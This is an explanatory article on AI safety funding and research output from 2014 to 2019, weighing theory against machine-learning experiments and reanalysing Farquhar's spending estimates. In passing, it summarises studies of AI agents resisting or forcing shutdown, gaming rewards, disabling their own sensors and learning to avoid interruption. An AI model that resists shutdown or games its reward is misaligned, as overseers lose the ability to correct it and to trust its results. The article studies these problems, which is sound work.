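# AI safety funding and research output by research type, 2014–2019

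## The field in 2014–2019 and the dispute about its priorities

AI safety, in the narrow sense, is research that people do because they or their funders want to prevent serious harm from very advanced AI. At the start of 2014, two small institutes, one in Berkeley and one in Oxford, did almost all of it. By the end of 2019, universities, non-profits and several large AI companies had people working on it. The usual account is that the early field favoured theories of ideal agents over experiments on machine learning, which was producing most of the progress in AI. Enough budgets, grant lists and bibliographies survive to check this account.

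### Machine learning, alignment and two ways of working

Machine learning is the branch of AI in which a program learns a skill from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Much of it uses neural networks, which are large networks of simple arithmetic units. Training adjusts the strengths of the connections between units, example by example, until the outputs are right. Deep learning is machine learning with networks of many layers. Neural networks are decades old, but making them deep took better hardware, and they spread very quickly from 2012 (Burden et al., 2023, *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline*). Within a few years they could recognise images, play most Atari games at human level and beat a world champion at Go. The game-playing systems used reinforcement learning, in which a program, called an agent, tries actions and learns from a numerical reward.

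Burden and colleagues define alignment as the problem of getting an AI system to behave according to the values of a person, an institution or humanity as a whole. Many writers use "AI alignment" and "AI safety" almost interchangeably, though safety also includes strategy research, which is non-technical work on forecasting, policy and governance.

In 2015, Nate Soares of the Berkeley institute and colleagues studied whether an AI system would let people switch it off. They considered an idealised agent that always picks the action with the highest expected score. Such an agent has a reason to resist shutdown if shutdown scores low, and a reason to get its overseers to shut it down if shutdown scores high. If the designers balance the scores so that the agent is indifferent, then, in Burden and colleagues' summary, it has an incentive to take large risks and force a shutdown in all but the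 best outcomes. These conclusions follow from the definition of the agent, so nobody had to build one to reach them.

Jan Leike and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind took an experimental approach in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017). They built a set of tiny game worlds, each posing one safety problem, such as how to finish a task without damaging side effects, or whether an agent would game its reward. They then ran leading algorithms of the day in those worlds, and the algorithms did very poorly on safety. That finding depends on the algorithms they chose. A theorem about ideal agents avoids this limitation but may not apply to anything people ever build, and a good part of the dispute over priorities is about this tradeoff.

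### The organisations

The Berkeley institute is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). According to the *Timeline of AI safety*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others started it in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Its mathematical research programme, called agent foundations, concerns how idealised agents should reason, decide and trust their successors. The Oxford institute is the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded in 2005. *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), a guest post by Sebastian Farquhar for AI Impacts, describes FHI's work in 2014 as "macrostrategy" (very broad questions about humanity's prospects), with only limited technical work.

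Two funders appear repeatedly. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a Boston non-profit founded in 2014 by the physicist Max Tegmark, the Skype founder Jaan Tallinn and others, ran an early grant competition for AI safety research. Open Philanthropy funds a much broader range of causes and made AI safety a focus area in 2016. It began as a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). It changed its name to Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025), so records from the period use the old name.

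Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, set up the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2016. Much of its early research is about how a machine could work out what people want by watching what they do.

The remaining groups were at companies: DeepMind, a London laboratory that Google bought in 2014; OpenAI, in San Francisco; and Google Brain, Google's own deep-learning group. All three had safety researchers by the end of 2016, but only a few, and AI Impacts notes that most of DeepMind's new hires arrived right at the end of that year. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind jointly published a method for training an agent on human judgements. A person watches two short clips of the agent's behaviour and picks the better one, and the system learns a reward function from many such choices.

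### A short timeline

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), a work of theory, drew together more than a decade of argument about what could go wrong with an AI system far more capable than people. *The AI Safety Landscape*, a blog post from December 2016, credits the book with a large change in who was willing to voice concern. The post tentatively attributes this change to the book looking academic and neutral enough to cite, while MIRI's versions of similar arguments had little prestige in universities.

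In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) held a conference in Puerto Rico and issued an open letter calling for research on keeping AI robust and beneficial. The signatories included research leaders at Facebook, IBM and Microsoft and the founders of DeepMind. FLI's *$11M AI safety research program launched* (2015) says this breadth of agreement led Elon Musk to fund a grant programme. FLI announced the winning teams that summer. In December Musk, Sam Altman and others founded OpenAI.

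"Concrete Problems in AI Safety," by researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, appeared in June 2016. It listed five problems, including side effects and reward gaming, and proposed experiments on each using the machine learning of the time. Richard Ngo, who has worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI, describes it in the 2026 series *What just happened?* as an early step in a partial shift towards a more pragmatic and empirical approach. He dates the shift to around the time that OpenAI started and Open Philanthropy became active. Although it is the paper most often cited for this empirical turn, it contains no experiments of its own. CHAI also opened in 2016.

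MIRI also moved a little toward machine learning. At a 2016 conference, one of its researchers, Taylor, presented *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, which described a new project based on the idea that future general AI might share many qualities with present-day machine learning. *The AI Safety Landscape* described one of MIRI's talks that year as a bit hard to tell apart from a talk by a speaker with mainstream affiliations. This is weak evidence about how MIRI's staff spent their time, since a talk about an agenda describes plans, and researchers can study learning systems without running experiments. Near the end of 2018, MIRI announced that it would keep its new research private by default.

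### What the dispute is about

People who say the field leaned towards theory make different claims about different years. The essay *The Need for ML Safety Researchers* (June 2018) contrasts "philosophical, abstract reasoning about the nature of intelligence" at FHI and MIRI with machine learning, and calls for researchers who could bridge the gap. By then the companies had employed people roughly like this for well over a year. AI Impacts makes the narrower claim that MIRI's agenda put little emphasis on deep learning in 2014 and that the field had diversified considerably by the start of 2017.

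Burden and colleagues place the "largely theoretical work" before 2014 and say that experimental work grew from then on. If they are right, the usual story mainly describes the years before this period. In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, Ngo says that when community members got absorbed in technical topics in conversation, the topics were typically decision theory or agent foundations more than machine learning. That could easily be true even if the community's money was going elsewhere.

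The version of the dispute that surviving records can test is whether more money, working time and publication went into theories of ideal agents than into experiments on machine-learning systems from 2014 to 2019. The word "neglect", which is often used in this dispute, also implies that there should have been more of something, and it means little until the speaker names a standard.

The dispute is partly factual, but it also reflects a disagreement about what sort of problem alignment is. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* argues that basically all progress in deep learning has come from experiment, often through crude hacks and intuition, and that mathematical proofs are therefore a doubtful route to aligning such systems. (It is criticizing later work by Paul Christiano, formerly of OpenAI, but the argument applies just as well to agent foundations.) According to Burden and colleagues,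 MIRI's researchers were worried by a large and widening gap between the systems people could train and the systems they could understand, and concluded that somebody first had to work out rigorously what intelligence is. The same chapter points out that if deep learning scales up to superintelligence fairly directly, the mathematics will probably arrive too late. People who expect fast progress from deep learning will therefore tend to see the early theory as a poor use of scarce researchers, while those who think trained networks are close to impossible to align as they stand will not.

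John Wentworth criticizes the field from the other direction in *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), accusing the large majority of safety researchers of working on easy problems. Wentworth suggests a selection effect, in which newcomers who take on hard problems leave after finding no way to approach them, while those who take on easy ones have something to show after a few months, keep going and keep getting funded. One critical reader replied that much of this is sensible attention to tractable problems. The essay describes recent years, so it is poor evidence about 2014–2019.

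In *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology*, Ngo (2026) says that Open Philanthropy and various other groups, Ngo's past self included, made a significant mistake by pushing hard for alignment researchers to put their ideas in terms that mainstream machine-learning researchers would accept. This complaint may apply to earlier years too. Together with the remark about conversation, it suggests that the community liked to talk about agent foundations while a large funder pulled towards machine learning. These two observations are compatible, and they would mean that agent foundations featured more prominently in a forum archive than in a grant list.

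Readers of Ngo's series disagreed about the theory itself. In the comments under *What just happened?*, one objected that only a few people had come close to seriously trying to develop a physics-like theory of intelligence, compared with the effort put into optimising deep learning. Another, who had contributed to agent foundations from very early on, doubted that it had much connection to the AI systems now being developed and called it an extremely fun field of mathematics and philosophy. Safety experiments also look tiny when compared, as in the first comment, with all of deep learning.

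### Why money, people and papers can disagree

Growth in spending on experiments can partly be growth in salaries. AI Impacts estimates that a researcher who left a lightly funded non-profit job for OpenAI would cost roughly ten times as much, and several key researchers moved from non-profits and universities to OpenAI and DeepMind in this period. Their output did not necessarily rise nearly as much, although AI Impacts allows that a researcher could conceivably be ten times more valuable at DeepMind than elsewhere. In a hypothetical field with ten theorists at a non-profit and one experimenter at a company who costs ten times as much as a theorist, half of the money would go to experiments, but only one researcher in eleven would do them.

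Grant money is also spent later than it is awarded. FLI chose its grantees in 2015, but funds take months to get through university bureaucracy, and AI Impacts assumes that the grantees spent nothing until 2016. The same project will therefore appear under different years in a list of awards and an estimate of spending. When a funder gives general support to an organisation, the grant record does not show whether the money paid for proofs or experiments.

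Counting people avoids the salary problem but creates others. Many researchers gave only part of their time to safety, and for the companies, AI Impacts had to estimate that part from conversations with some of the researchers and with outsiders. Researchers are also hard to assign to a single research type when their work changes or spans several. Christiano wrote several agent foundations papers, then went to OpenAI and worked on training systems with human feedback. Throughout, he also developed long theoretical arguments about how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

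A count of papers gives equal weight to a proof that took three years and a workshop paper that took three weeks. A paper's subject also doesn't reliably indicate its method. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues observe in *Surveying Safety-relevant AI Characteristics* that the safety literature usually pairs a particular risk with a particular kind of agent, such as a reinforcement learner. Such a paper may train an agent or only reason about one. A lot of safety writing is also never published in journals. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes a community that trains, funds and publishes its own researchers outside the academic system. The Alignment Forum, a website for such work, opened in 2018, so a count that leaves out online posts can miss a good deal of it.

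MIRI's decision in late 2018 to stop publishing by default made paper counts an even less reliable measure of theoretical research, the kind in dispute. The institute could now employ mathematicians for a year without publishing any of their work. A drop in theory papers after that date may therefore reflect less theoretical research, or only less publication by MIRI.

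## Rules for deciding what counts as safety work and as theory or experiment

The totals for theory and experiments can change a great deal depending on which work is counted as AI safety and which of that work is counted as theory.

### Which work is AI safety

For the spending estimates in *Changes in funding in the AI safety field*, Farquhar counted projects that the people running them, or others in the field, described as AI safety. When only part of an organisation's work was on safety, he estimated the fraction from its mix of projects. He left out people who worked on verification (proving that a program meets its specification), auditing or transparency for reasons other than safety. This rule is easy to apply because nobody has to read the papers, and it probably catches most people who saw themselves as working on AI safety. But the result depends on whom he asked and on who used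 the label, which some researchers had reasons to avoid.

In *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, Riedel and Deibel judged papers one at a time. TAI is transformative AI, meaning AI that would change society about as much as the industrial revolution did. They included a paper if concern about TAI directly motivated it and its contents bore on that concern, and excluded it if its authors would probably have written it without that concern. The paper did not have to mention TAI. They wanted to avoid penalising authors who left TAI out for the sake of appearances, without including every paper on adversarial examples, most of which are written for other reasons. They admit that judging motives is subjective.

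*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) shows why the rules did not require an explicit mention. It argues that people can discuss accidents productively without bringing in superintelligence, and that bringing it in can make the discussion needlessly speculative. It presents its problems as practical issues with machine learning, so a coder who knew nothing about the authors could easily take much of the paper for ordinary engineering.

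Riedel and Deibel's test is probably harder for experimental papers to pass than for theoretical ones. People could have many motives for making an image classifier more reliable, but few would prove theorems about superintelligent agents resisting shutdown unless such agents worried them. Some might do it out of curiosity. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) gives the intrinsic interest of the subject as one of two reasons to study the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that equals or exceeds people across a wide variety of tasks. Riedel and Deibel also lean towards including speculative papers. They generally include work on the decision-theoretic foundations of AGI and exclude work on the safety of self-driving cars. Their database may therefore tilt somewhat towards theory.

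Another rule is to classify research by topic, regardless of motive, so that all work on robustness, verification or interpretability counts as safety work. Safety researchers do use such headings. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (2020), for example, adopts Ortega and Maini's 2018 division of safety into specification, robustness and assurance. If a robot vacuum is rewarded for collecting dirt, it might puncture its bag and collect the same dirt forever, which is a specification problem. Breaking a vase because it never encountered one in training is a robustness problem. Assurance concerns whether people can understand the robot's controller and switch it off. These headings are useful for organising safety research, but they also cover a lot of research with no connection to advanced AI.

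Adversarial examples show most clearly how counting by topic can enlarge the total. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a trained system gets it wrong. The November 2019 version of Carlini (2018), a computer-security researcher's reading list on these attacks, links to an unfiltered list of more than 1,000 papers. Riedel and Deibel's core collection has about 360 items, covering five years of work from all the safety organisations they tracked and including strategy research. Some of the 1,000 papers would pass a test of motive, but this one topic is nearly three times the size of the whole core collection. According to Waseda University's *New pages*, the list had grown to 13,697 entries when Carlini's updates stopped in September 2025, so anyone who searches by topic now also needs to check dates.

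"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (Amodei et al., 2016) treats transparency and security, including attacks by malicious adversaries, as neighbouring subjects outside its five problems. But it also mentions adversarial inputs as one way a learned reward function could fail, so research on adversarial attacks is hard to classify as either safety work or something else.

The same thing happens with funding. In May 2017 DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, launched a four-year programme on explainable AI. Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, describe 11 teams that built explainable systems and one that studied the psychology of explanation. The programme was for people such as intelligence analysts, who have to decide which of an algorithm's many recommendations to trust, and operators of autonomous vehicles. It was not set up to prevent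 harm from very advanced AI, but some of its techniques would look familiar to a safety researcher. A team led by the company Charles River Analytics looked inside trained networks for concepts that a person would recognise, then included or removed those concepts to see how the system's behaviour changed.

Charles River Analytics valued its four-year contract at close to $8 million, and Daigle (2017) reported the same figure that June in *Team investigates artificial intelligence, machine learning in DARPA project*. This single award, at about $2 million a year, was larger in total than Farquhar's estimate of about $6.6 million for the entire safety field's spending in 2016. DARPA also wanted its teams to test their systems on people, comparing users who saw explanations with users who saw partial ones or none. Nearly all of this money would count as spending on experiments. A topic rule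 therefore produces a much larger field that looks overwhelmingly experimental, regardless of what the people worried about advanced AI were doing.

Any rule leaves some borderline cases. Everitt and colleagues compare the research agendas of several groups, including one from the University of California, Berkeley, that covers secure computing, continual learning and explainable decisions. They remark that its connection to AGI "has all but vanished". This agenda counts as safety work if classified by topic but probably not if classified by motive, and under Farquhar's rule the answer depends on whom he asked.

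Motive is the right criterion because the dispute is about the priorities of people who worried about advanced AI, even though motive is harder to observe than topic. Farquhar's rule approximates motive well enough for organisations, and Riedel and Deibel's does so for papers. The two rules can disagree when an academic accepts a safety funder's grant for work that would have happened anyway. The money counts as AI safety funding in the narrow sense because of the funder's motive, but Riedel and Deibel would exclude the resulting paper.

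### Theory, experiment and mixed work

Riedel and Deibel divide their papers into technical safety and "meta safety", their name for strategy research. The technical class includes both agent foundations and robustness, so comparing theory with experiments requires sorting the technical papers again.

Three codes are enough for this:

- **Theoretical:** the main result is a proof, a formal model or a conceptual argument, and no experiment on a learning system carries the claim.
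- **Empirical:** the main result rests on training, testing or measuring machine-learning systems, or on data from people interacting with them.
- **Mixed:** two reasonable coders could choose either of the other codes, as with a formal model that comes with a small simulation.

It often helps to ask whether a paper's main claim would still stand without its experiments. If so, the paper is theoretical; otherwise, it is empirical. Four well-known papers illustrate this test and where it is difficult to apply.

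*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) is about how a reasoner should assign probabilities to mathematical statements that it has not had time to prove or refute. Standard probability theory does not help, because it requires that if A implies B, B must be at least as probable as A. Since 1 + 1 = 2 implies every true statement about the digits of π, a perfect probabilistic reasoner would have to be as sure of the true value of the 87,653rd digit as of 1 + 1 = 2.

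"Logical Induction", a paper by five MIRI researchers, treats probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents means a probability of 50%. The paper's criterion is, very roughly, that no trader with an efficiently computable strategy and a limited tolerance for risk can make unlimited profits. The paper gives an algorithm that meets this criterion and proves that many desirable properties follow from the criterion. For example, if the late digits of π are hard to predict, the algorithm eventually gives a probability of about 10% to the claim that a given late digit is a 7.

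The paper counts as theory because its main result is a construction with proofs. The paper describes the algorithm as "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical", because it uses its resources inefficiently and its guarantees hold only in the long run. A keyword search might still file the paper under machine learning, since words such as "algorithm" and "learns" appear throughout.

Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, stayed closer to machine learning. In their main example, a warehouse robot can sort boxes indoors or earn a larger reward by going outside to carry boxes in. Half the time it rains, and a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside. The robot earns nothing on those trips, so it may learn to stay indoors, which its designers did not want. Orseau and Armstrong address this by treating an interruption as a temporary override of the agent's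 own behaviour, not as an event in its surroundings. They call an agent safely interruptible if, in the long run, it learns to act as though nobody would ever interrupt it again.

Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, already has this property, and that Sarsa, another standard algorithm, does not. Both algorithms estimate how much reward will follow each action. Q-learning assumes that the agent will choose the best available action next, even if it doesn't. Sarsa uses the action the agent takes, so forced actions distort its estimates. Orseau and Armstrong fixed Sarsa by making it update on an action drawn from its own uninterrupted behaviour. They also proved a weaker version of the result for an ideal agent that no computer could run.

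"Safely Interruptible Agents" counts as theory because it proves results about machine learning algorithms without training any agents. Its results for Q-learning and Sarsa assume a finite world in which the agent keeps a separate estimate for every action in every state and tries each of them infinitely often. The large networks that play Atari games do not meet these assumptions, so finding out how they respond to interruptions would require an experiment.

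"Safely Interruptible Agents" also shows why an author's employer does not determine whether a paper is theory or experiment. Orseau worked at DeepMind. Armstrong was at FHI and also listed MIRI, whose blog announcement, *new paper safely interruptible agents* (2016), describes him as a MIRI research associate. Riedel and Deibel split the credit for a paper equally among its organisations, which would give each of these three a third. Assuming that DeepMind does experiments would then misclassify a third of a purely mathematical paper as empirical work. MIRI had a machine-learning agenda as well as one for agent foundations, so its empirical work could be misclassified as theory. Jessica Taylor, the first author of the machine-learning agenda, also co-wrote "Logical Induction".

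"Concrete Problems" is harder to code than either of these. Amodei and colleagues describe their focus as the empirical study of practical safety problems, in contrast to MIRI's work, which they call more philosophical. Their running example is a cleaning robot, which might knock over a vase to clean faster or disable its own vision so that it finds no mess. The experiments they propose but did not carry out include having an agent move a block through a toy world without hitting randomly placed vases, and building a speech recogniser that detects when noise or an unfamiliar accent has made it unreliable.

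*Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) describes itself as a survey and taxonomy of 170 papers. If a coder had to choose between theoretical and empirical, theoretical would fit better, because the paper's main product is a way of dividing up the problem. But much of the literature it reviews is experimental, and a coder could reasonably say that its claims rest on that work, so mixed is the safer code. The paper should not be coded as empirical just because its authors wanted experiments, since published research agendas are often never carried out.

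Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, did run experiments. This was the joint OpenAI and DeepMind work on learning a reward function from a person's choices between clips. Each clip lasted one or two seconds, and a neural network assigned a reward to each moment of it. If the rewards in two clips add up to R₁ and R₂, the model's prediction is that the person will prefer the first clip with probability

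exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)).

Training adjusted the network until its predictions fit the person's choices, while the agent learned to maximize the predicted reward.

On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained with about 700 comparisons nearly matched agents that had access to the true reward. Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 human comparisons each, were more uneven, and on Qbert the agent never got past the first level with human feedback. The researchers also used 900 comparisons to teach a simulated robot to do backflips, for which they had no reward function, in less than an hour. When they gathered comparisons only at the start of training, a Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and kept the rally going indefinitely.

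"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" is clearly empirical, because without the training runs little would be left except the formula, which is a version of a statistical model from 1952. This label describes the kind of evidence, not its strength. Each curve for real human feedback comes from a single run, and on two of the robotics tasks one of the authors supplied the feedback. It is harder to decide whether the paper counts as safety work. Christiano and colleagues cite concerns about misaligned AI, including those in Bostrom's book, but they also cite a long line of earlier work on learning from human ratings, and somebody might well have written a similar paper without any concern about advanced AI. Most coders would probably still include it because of who wrote it and why, but they would include "Logical Induction" without hesitation.

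### Bounds on the empirical share

Let T, E and M be the amounts of theoretical, empirical and mixed work. These can be papers, dollars or full-time researchers, as long as all three are in the same unit. The empirical share is lowest if all the mixed work is really theory and highest if all of it is really empirical:

low bound = E / (T + E + M)

high bound = (E + M) / (T + E + M)

If four of ten papers are theoretical, three empirical and three mixed, the low bound for the empirical share is 3/10, or 30%, and the high bound, which includes the mixed papers, is 6/10, or 60%. Theory is ahead at the low bound and experiments are ahead at the high bound, so it is unclear which had more. With six theoretical papers, three empirical and one mixed, the bounds would be 30% and 40%, and theory would be ahead at both.

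The bounds reflect only uncertainty about how to code the mixed papers. They are not a confidence interval, and they don't account for missing papers or a poor definition of safety work. Suppose someone with a looser definition adds ten experimental papers on adversarial examples to the original ten. Now 13 of the 20 papers are empirical, and the bounds rise to 65% and 80%, so experimental papers are the majority however the mixed papers are coded. Two people can therefore agree on how to code every paper they have in common and still reach opposite conclusions about the field.

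### Checking the codes

To find out how much the codes depend on the coder, two people should code the same papers separately, preferably without seeing where the authors worked, and then compare their answers. Suppose they do this for 100 papers and get these hypothetical results:

| | Coder B: theoretical | Coder B: mixed | Coder B: empirical |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coder A: theoretical | 33 | 6 | 1 |
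| Coder A: mixed | 6 | 9 | 5 |
| Coder A: empirical | 1 | 5 | 34 |

They agree on 33 + 9 + 34 = 76 papers. Some of that agreement would happen by luck. Each coder calls 40% of the papers theoretical, 20% mixed and 40% empirical, so if they handed out codes at random in those proportions they would still agree on 0.4² + 0.2² + 0.4² = 36% of them. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

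kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa here is (0.76 − 0.36) / (1 − 0.36), or about 0.63, on a scale where 0 is agreement no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This is decent but not excellent.

The effect of a disagreement between coders depends on which categories they chose. A disagreement between theoretical and mixed changes only the high bound, and one between mixed and empirical changes only the low bound. Disagreements between theoretical and empirical are more serious because they change both bounds, but there are only two in this example. Comparing only the totals would miss these differences, because both coders get bounds of exactly 40% and 60% even though they disagree about 24 papers.

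The decision about what counts as safety work needs the same check. Riedel and Deibel tagged papers that seemed borderline on a first pass for later review, and invited safety researchers to recommend classifications for a batch of them. A second coder should check the papers that the first coder confidently rejected as well as the borderline ones, since a biased rule could exclude good candidates without anyone noticing. Riedel and Deibel kept many of their rejected papers in the library under a "NotSafety" tag, so a second coder could still check those.

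## Estimates of total spending

Farquhar's post from early 2017 is the most detailed estimate of what the field spent in these years, because it lists each project with its budget. The Centre for Effective Altruism first published the post on its blog, and AI Impacts reposted it on 20 February 2017. The Future of Life Institute funded the research project behind it. The post ends with a forecast for 2017. The estimates for 2018 and 2019 mostly add up grants by funder, and none of them separates theory from experiments.

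### How Farquhar built his estimate

The post links to a spreadsheet of 45 projects. It gives each project's organisation, a field such as technical safety or strategy, usually a narrower label such as "Logic" or "Value loading", and a budget for each year from 2014 to 2017. According to the post, more than 50 organisations had safety programmes in 2016, but the spreadsheet names about 33. Farquhar chose the labels by reading the abstracts of FLI's grants and the websites of the other projects. He thought some labels might be wrong but that the largest items were probably right.

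The budget estimates vary a lot in quality. For MIRI he used figures from the institute's 2016 fundraiser, and for FHI he relied on a conversation. The companies published nothing comparable, so he estimated the fraction of each researcher's time that went to safety and multiplied the total by $300,000 a year to cover salary, overheads and computing. Google Brain's $150,000 represents half of one researcher's time. OpenAI's $450,000 for 2016 represents one full-time researcher, apparently Christiano, and half of another's time. The main figure for theoretical research is therefore based on a published budget, while most of the estimated spending on learning systems is based on guesses about a handful of people.

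Farquhar treated FLI's grants differently because he wanted to count money in the year when people did the work. He assumed that every grantee spent nothing in 2015, 37% of the grant in 2016, 31% in 2017 and the remaining 32% later. He took these percentages from the grants as a whole, so they will be wrong for most individual projects.

His results, in millions of dollars, were:

| | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 (forecast) |
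| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Technical, universities | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.22 | 1.48 |
| Technical, companies | 0.00 | 0.70 | 1.60 | 2.10 |
| Technical, non-profits | 0.95 | 1.65 | 1.84 | 2.08 |
| **All technical** | **0.95** | **2.35** | **4.66** | **5.66** |
| Strategy | 0.80 | 0.93 | 1.50 | 2.14 |
| Ethics, outreach and rationality training | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 1.26 |
| **Total** | **1.75** | **3.28** | **6.56** | **9.09** |

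Spending roughly doubled in 2015 and again in 2016. Farquhar attributes most of the 2015 increase to growth at MIRI and the arrival of company researchers. In 2016, the FLI grantees started work and companies, especially DeepMind, spent more.

The post gives two totals for 2017, $9.09m in its table and $10.5m in the heading of a pie chart. Part of the difference comes from the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops on reasoning. The table leaves CFAR's 2017 spending blank, while the chart includes an assumed $1m. The remaining $0.4m or so is unexplained. Both totals leave out FLI's second round of grants and a centre that the deep-learning researcher Yoshua Bengio was setting up. Farquhar called his 2017 figures a very loose guess, and he had not asked the research centres how fast they expected to hire.

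The table also appears to have swapped ethics and outreach, since the spreadsheet's ethics projects total $1.10m for 2017 and the table lists that amount under outreach. Growth in strategy budgets in 2016 is given as about 20% in the text but about 60% in the table. These slips don't affect the technical lines, which add up, but they suggest that Farquhar put the estimate together quickly.

### Splitting the technical spending

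Farquhar did not divide technical work into theory and experiments, but his spreadsheet has enough detail for somebody else to try.

In 2014, the whole technical budget was MIRI's $0.95m, labelled "Logic" in the spreadsheet, so the empirical share was 0%. All of FHI's $0.80m is counted as strategy, although according to the post FHI did some limited technical work. Even if a tenth of FHI's budget had paid for safety experiments, which seems generous, the empirical share would have been about 8%.

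In 2015, MIRI accounts for $1.65m and the three companies for $0.70m (DeepMind $0.40m, OpenAI $0.15m and Google Brain $0.15m). The spreadsheet labels all three company teams "Technical Deep RL", meaning deep reinforcement learning (reinforcement learning with deep neural networks). If all the work under this label was empirical, the empirical share of the $2.35m total is 30%. This is a single figure rather than a range because Farquhar's schedule lists no spending by the university grantees that year.

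The technical spending of $4.66m in 2016 falls into three parts:

- About $1.85m is clearly theoretical. MIRI's general budget is $1.75m of this and its FLI grant $0.09m. The other $0.01m is a Cambridge project on applying formal verification to reflective reasoning.
- Another $1.65m has the deep reinforcement learning label: $1.00m at DeepMind, $0.45m at OpenAI, $0.15m at Google Brain and $0.05m at CHAI, which had only just opened.
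- The remaining $1.16m went to 19 university projects, all with FLI grants, on subjects from verification to machine ethics. The labels describe their topics and say little about their methods.

The empirical share of spending is 35% ($1.65m of $4.66m) if all the university money is counted as theory, and 60% ($2.81m) if it is all counted as experiments. The range is wide mostly because information is missing. Most of the 19 proposals could probably be classified by reading them, but work that truly combines theory and experiments would remain mixed. For experiments to reach half of the total, about $0.68m of the $1.16m in university money, or a little under 60%, would have to be empirical.

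Technical spending rose by $2.31m between 2015 and 2016. Work that was clearly theoretical accounted for only $0.20m of the rise, work labelled deep reinforcement learning for $0.95m, and uncoded university projects for $1.16m. MIRI was still the largest single recipient, but little of the new money went to research like MIRI's.

The same method applied to the 2017 forecast gives $2.09m for theory, $2.60m for deep reinforcement learning and $0.97m for the uncoded projects, so the empirical share is between 46% and 63%. Almost all of the increase under the deep reinforcement learning label comes from guesses that DeepMind's team would grow from $1.0m to $1.5m and CHAI from $0.05m to $0.50m. The CHAI figure is a doubtful measure of experimental work because the spreadsheet describes its programme as "IRL", inverse reinforcement learning (inferring the reward an agent is pursuing from its behaviour),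 which researchers can study with formal models or with trained systems. Treating CHAI as uncoded lowers the bottom of the 2017 range to 37%, but makes a difference of only one percentage point in 2016.

The estimate of theoretical spending also has problems, though smaller ones. The $1.75m is MIRI's whole budget, and Farquhar says that MIRI did significant outreach. If $0.25m of it was not for research, the 2016 range becomes 37% to 64%. He may also have counted FLI's grant to MIRI twice, since he lists it separately from MIRI's budget, which probably already included it. Removing the duplicate moves the range by about a percentage point. Some of the budget must also have gone to MIRI's machine-learning agenda, which began in 2016, but MIRI's publications on that agenda by then were mostly problem statements and proposals.

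The FLI spending schedule also matters less than one might expect, because faster spending mainly increases the amount that nobody has coded. If the grantees had spent half their money in 2016 instead of 37%, the range would be 32% to 63%.

### The DeepMind line

DeepMind's $1.00m is the least reliable of the large figures in the spreadsheet, and it makes up 60% of the total under the deep reinforcement learning label. A note beside it describes it as a loose estimate from "LO and 3 new hires". LO is apparently Laurent Orseau, co-author of "Safely Interruptible Agents". His known safety work up to then, including that paper, was theoretical, so the label is misleading about his method, although his subject was reinforcement learning. At $300,000 per researcher, moving Orseau alone to the theoretical side lowers the 2016 range from 35–60% to 29–54%.

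A second problem is that Farquhar seems to have counted a full year of spending for researchers who were on DeepMind's safety team for only a small part of 2016, even though he was trying to count money when the work took place. CEA's version of the post puts the team at between three and four full-time equivalents at the end of 2016, based on anecdotes about hiring that DeepMind had not confirmed. Most of them had only just joined, but $1.00m is enough for three and a third researchers for the whole year. If Orseau worked all year and three others worked for the last two months, DeepMind spent about $0.45m.

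The next table shows how these and some other changes affect the 2016 figures, in millions of dollars. The two months and the higher cost in the last row are guesses.

| Assumption | Theoretical | Deep RL | Uncoded | Empirical share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Farquhar's figures as they stand | 1.85 | 1.65 | 1.16 | 35–60% |
| Orseau's work was theoretical | 2.15 | 1.35 | 1.16 | 29–54% |
| Half of DeepMind's spending was theoretical | 2.35 | 1.15 | 1.16 | 25–50% |
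| All of DeepMind's spending was theoretical | 2.85 | 0.65 | 1.16 | 14–39% |
| Three DeepMind hires worked only two months | 1.85 | 1.10 | 1.16 | 27–55% |
| Orseau theoretical and hires for two months | 2.15 | 0.80 | 1.16 | 19–48% |
| Company researchers cost $600,000 each | 1.85 | 3.25 | 1.16 | 52–70% |

The row that treats all of DeepMind's spending as theoretical almost certainly overstates spending on theory. The following year, DeepMind's researchers published the gridworlds and, with OpenAI, the method for learning from human comparisons, and at least some of the new hires were presumably working towards such experiments. The row that combines the Orseau and timing corrections seems more accurate than Farquhar's own figure. In that row, theory is ahead even if every uncoded university project was experimental, but only by a few percentage points, and a slightly different guess about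 hiring dates would reverse this.

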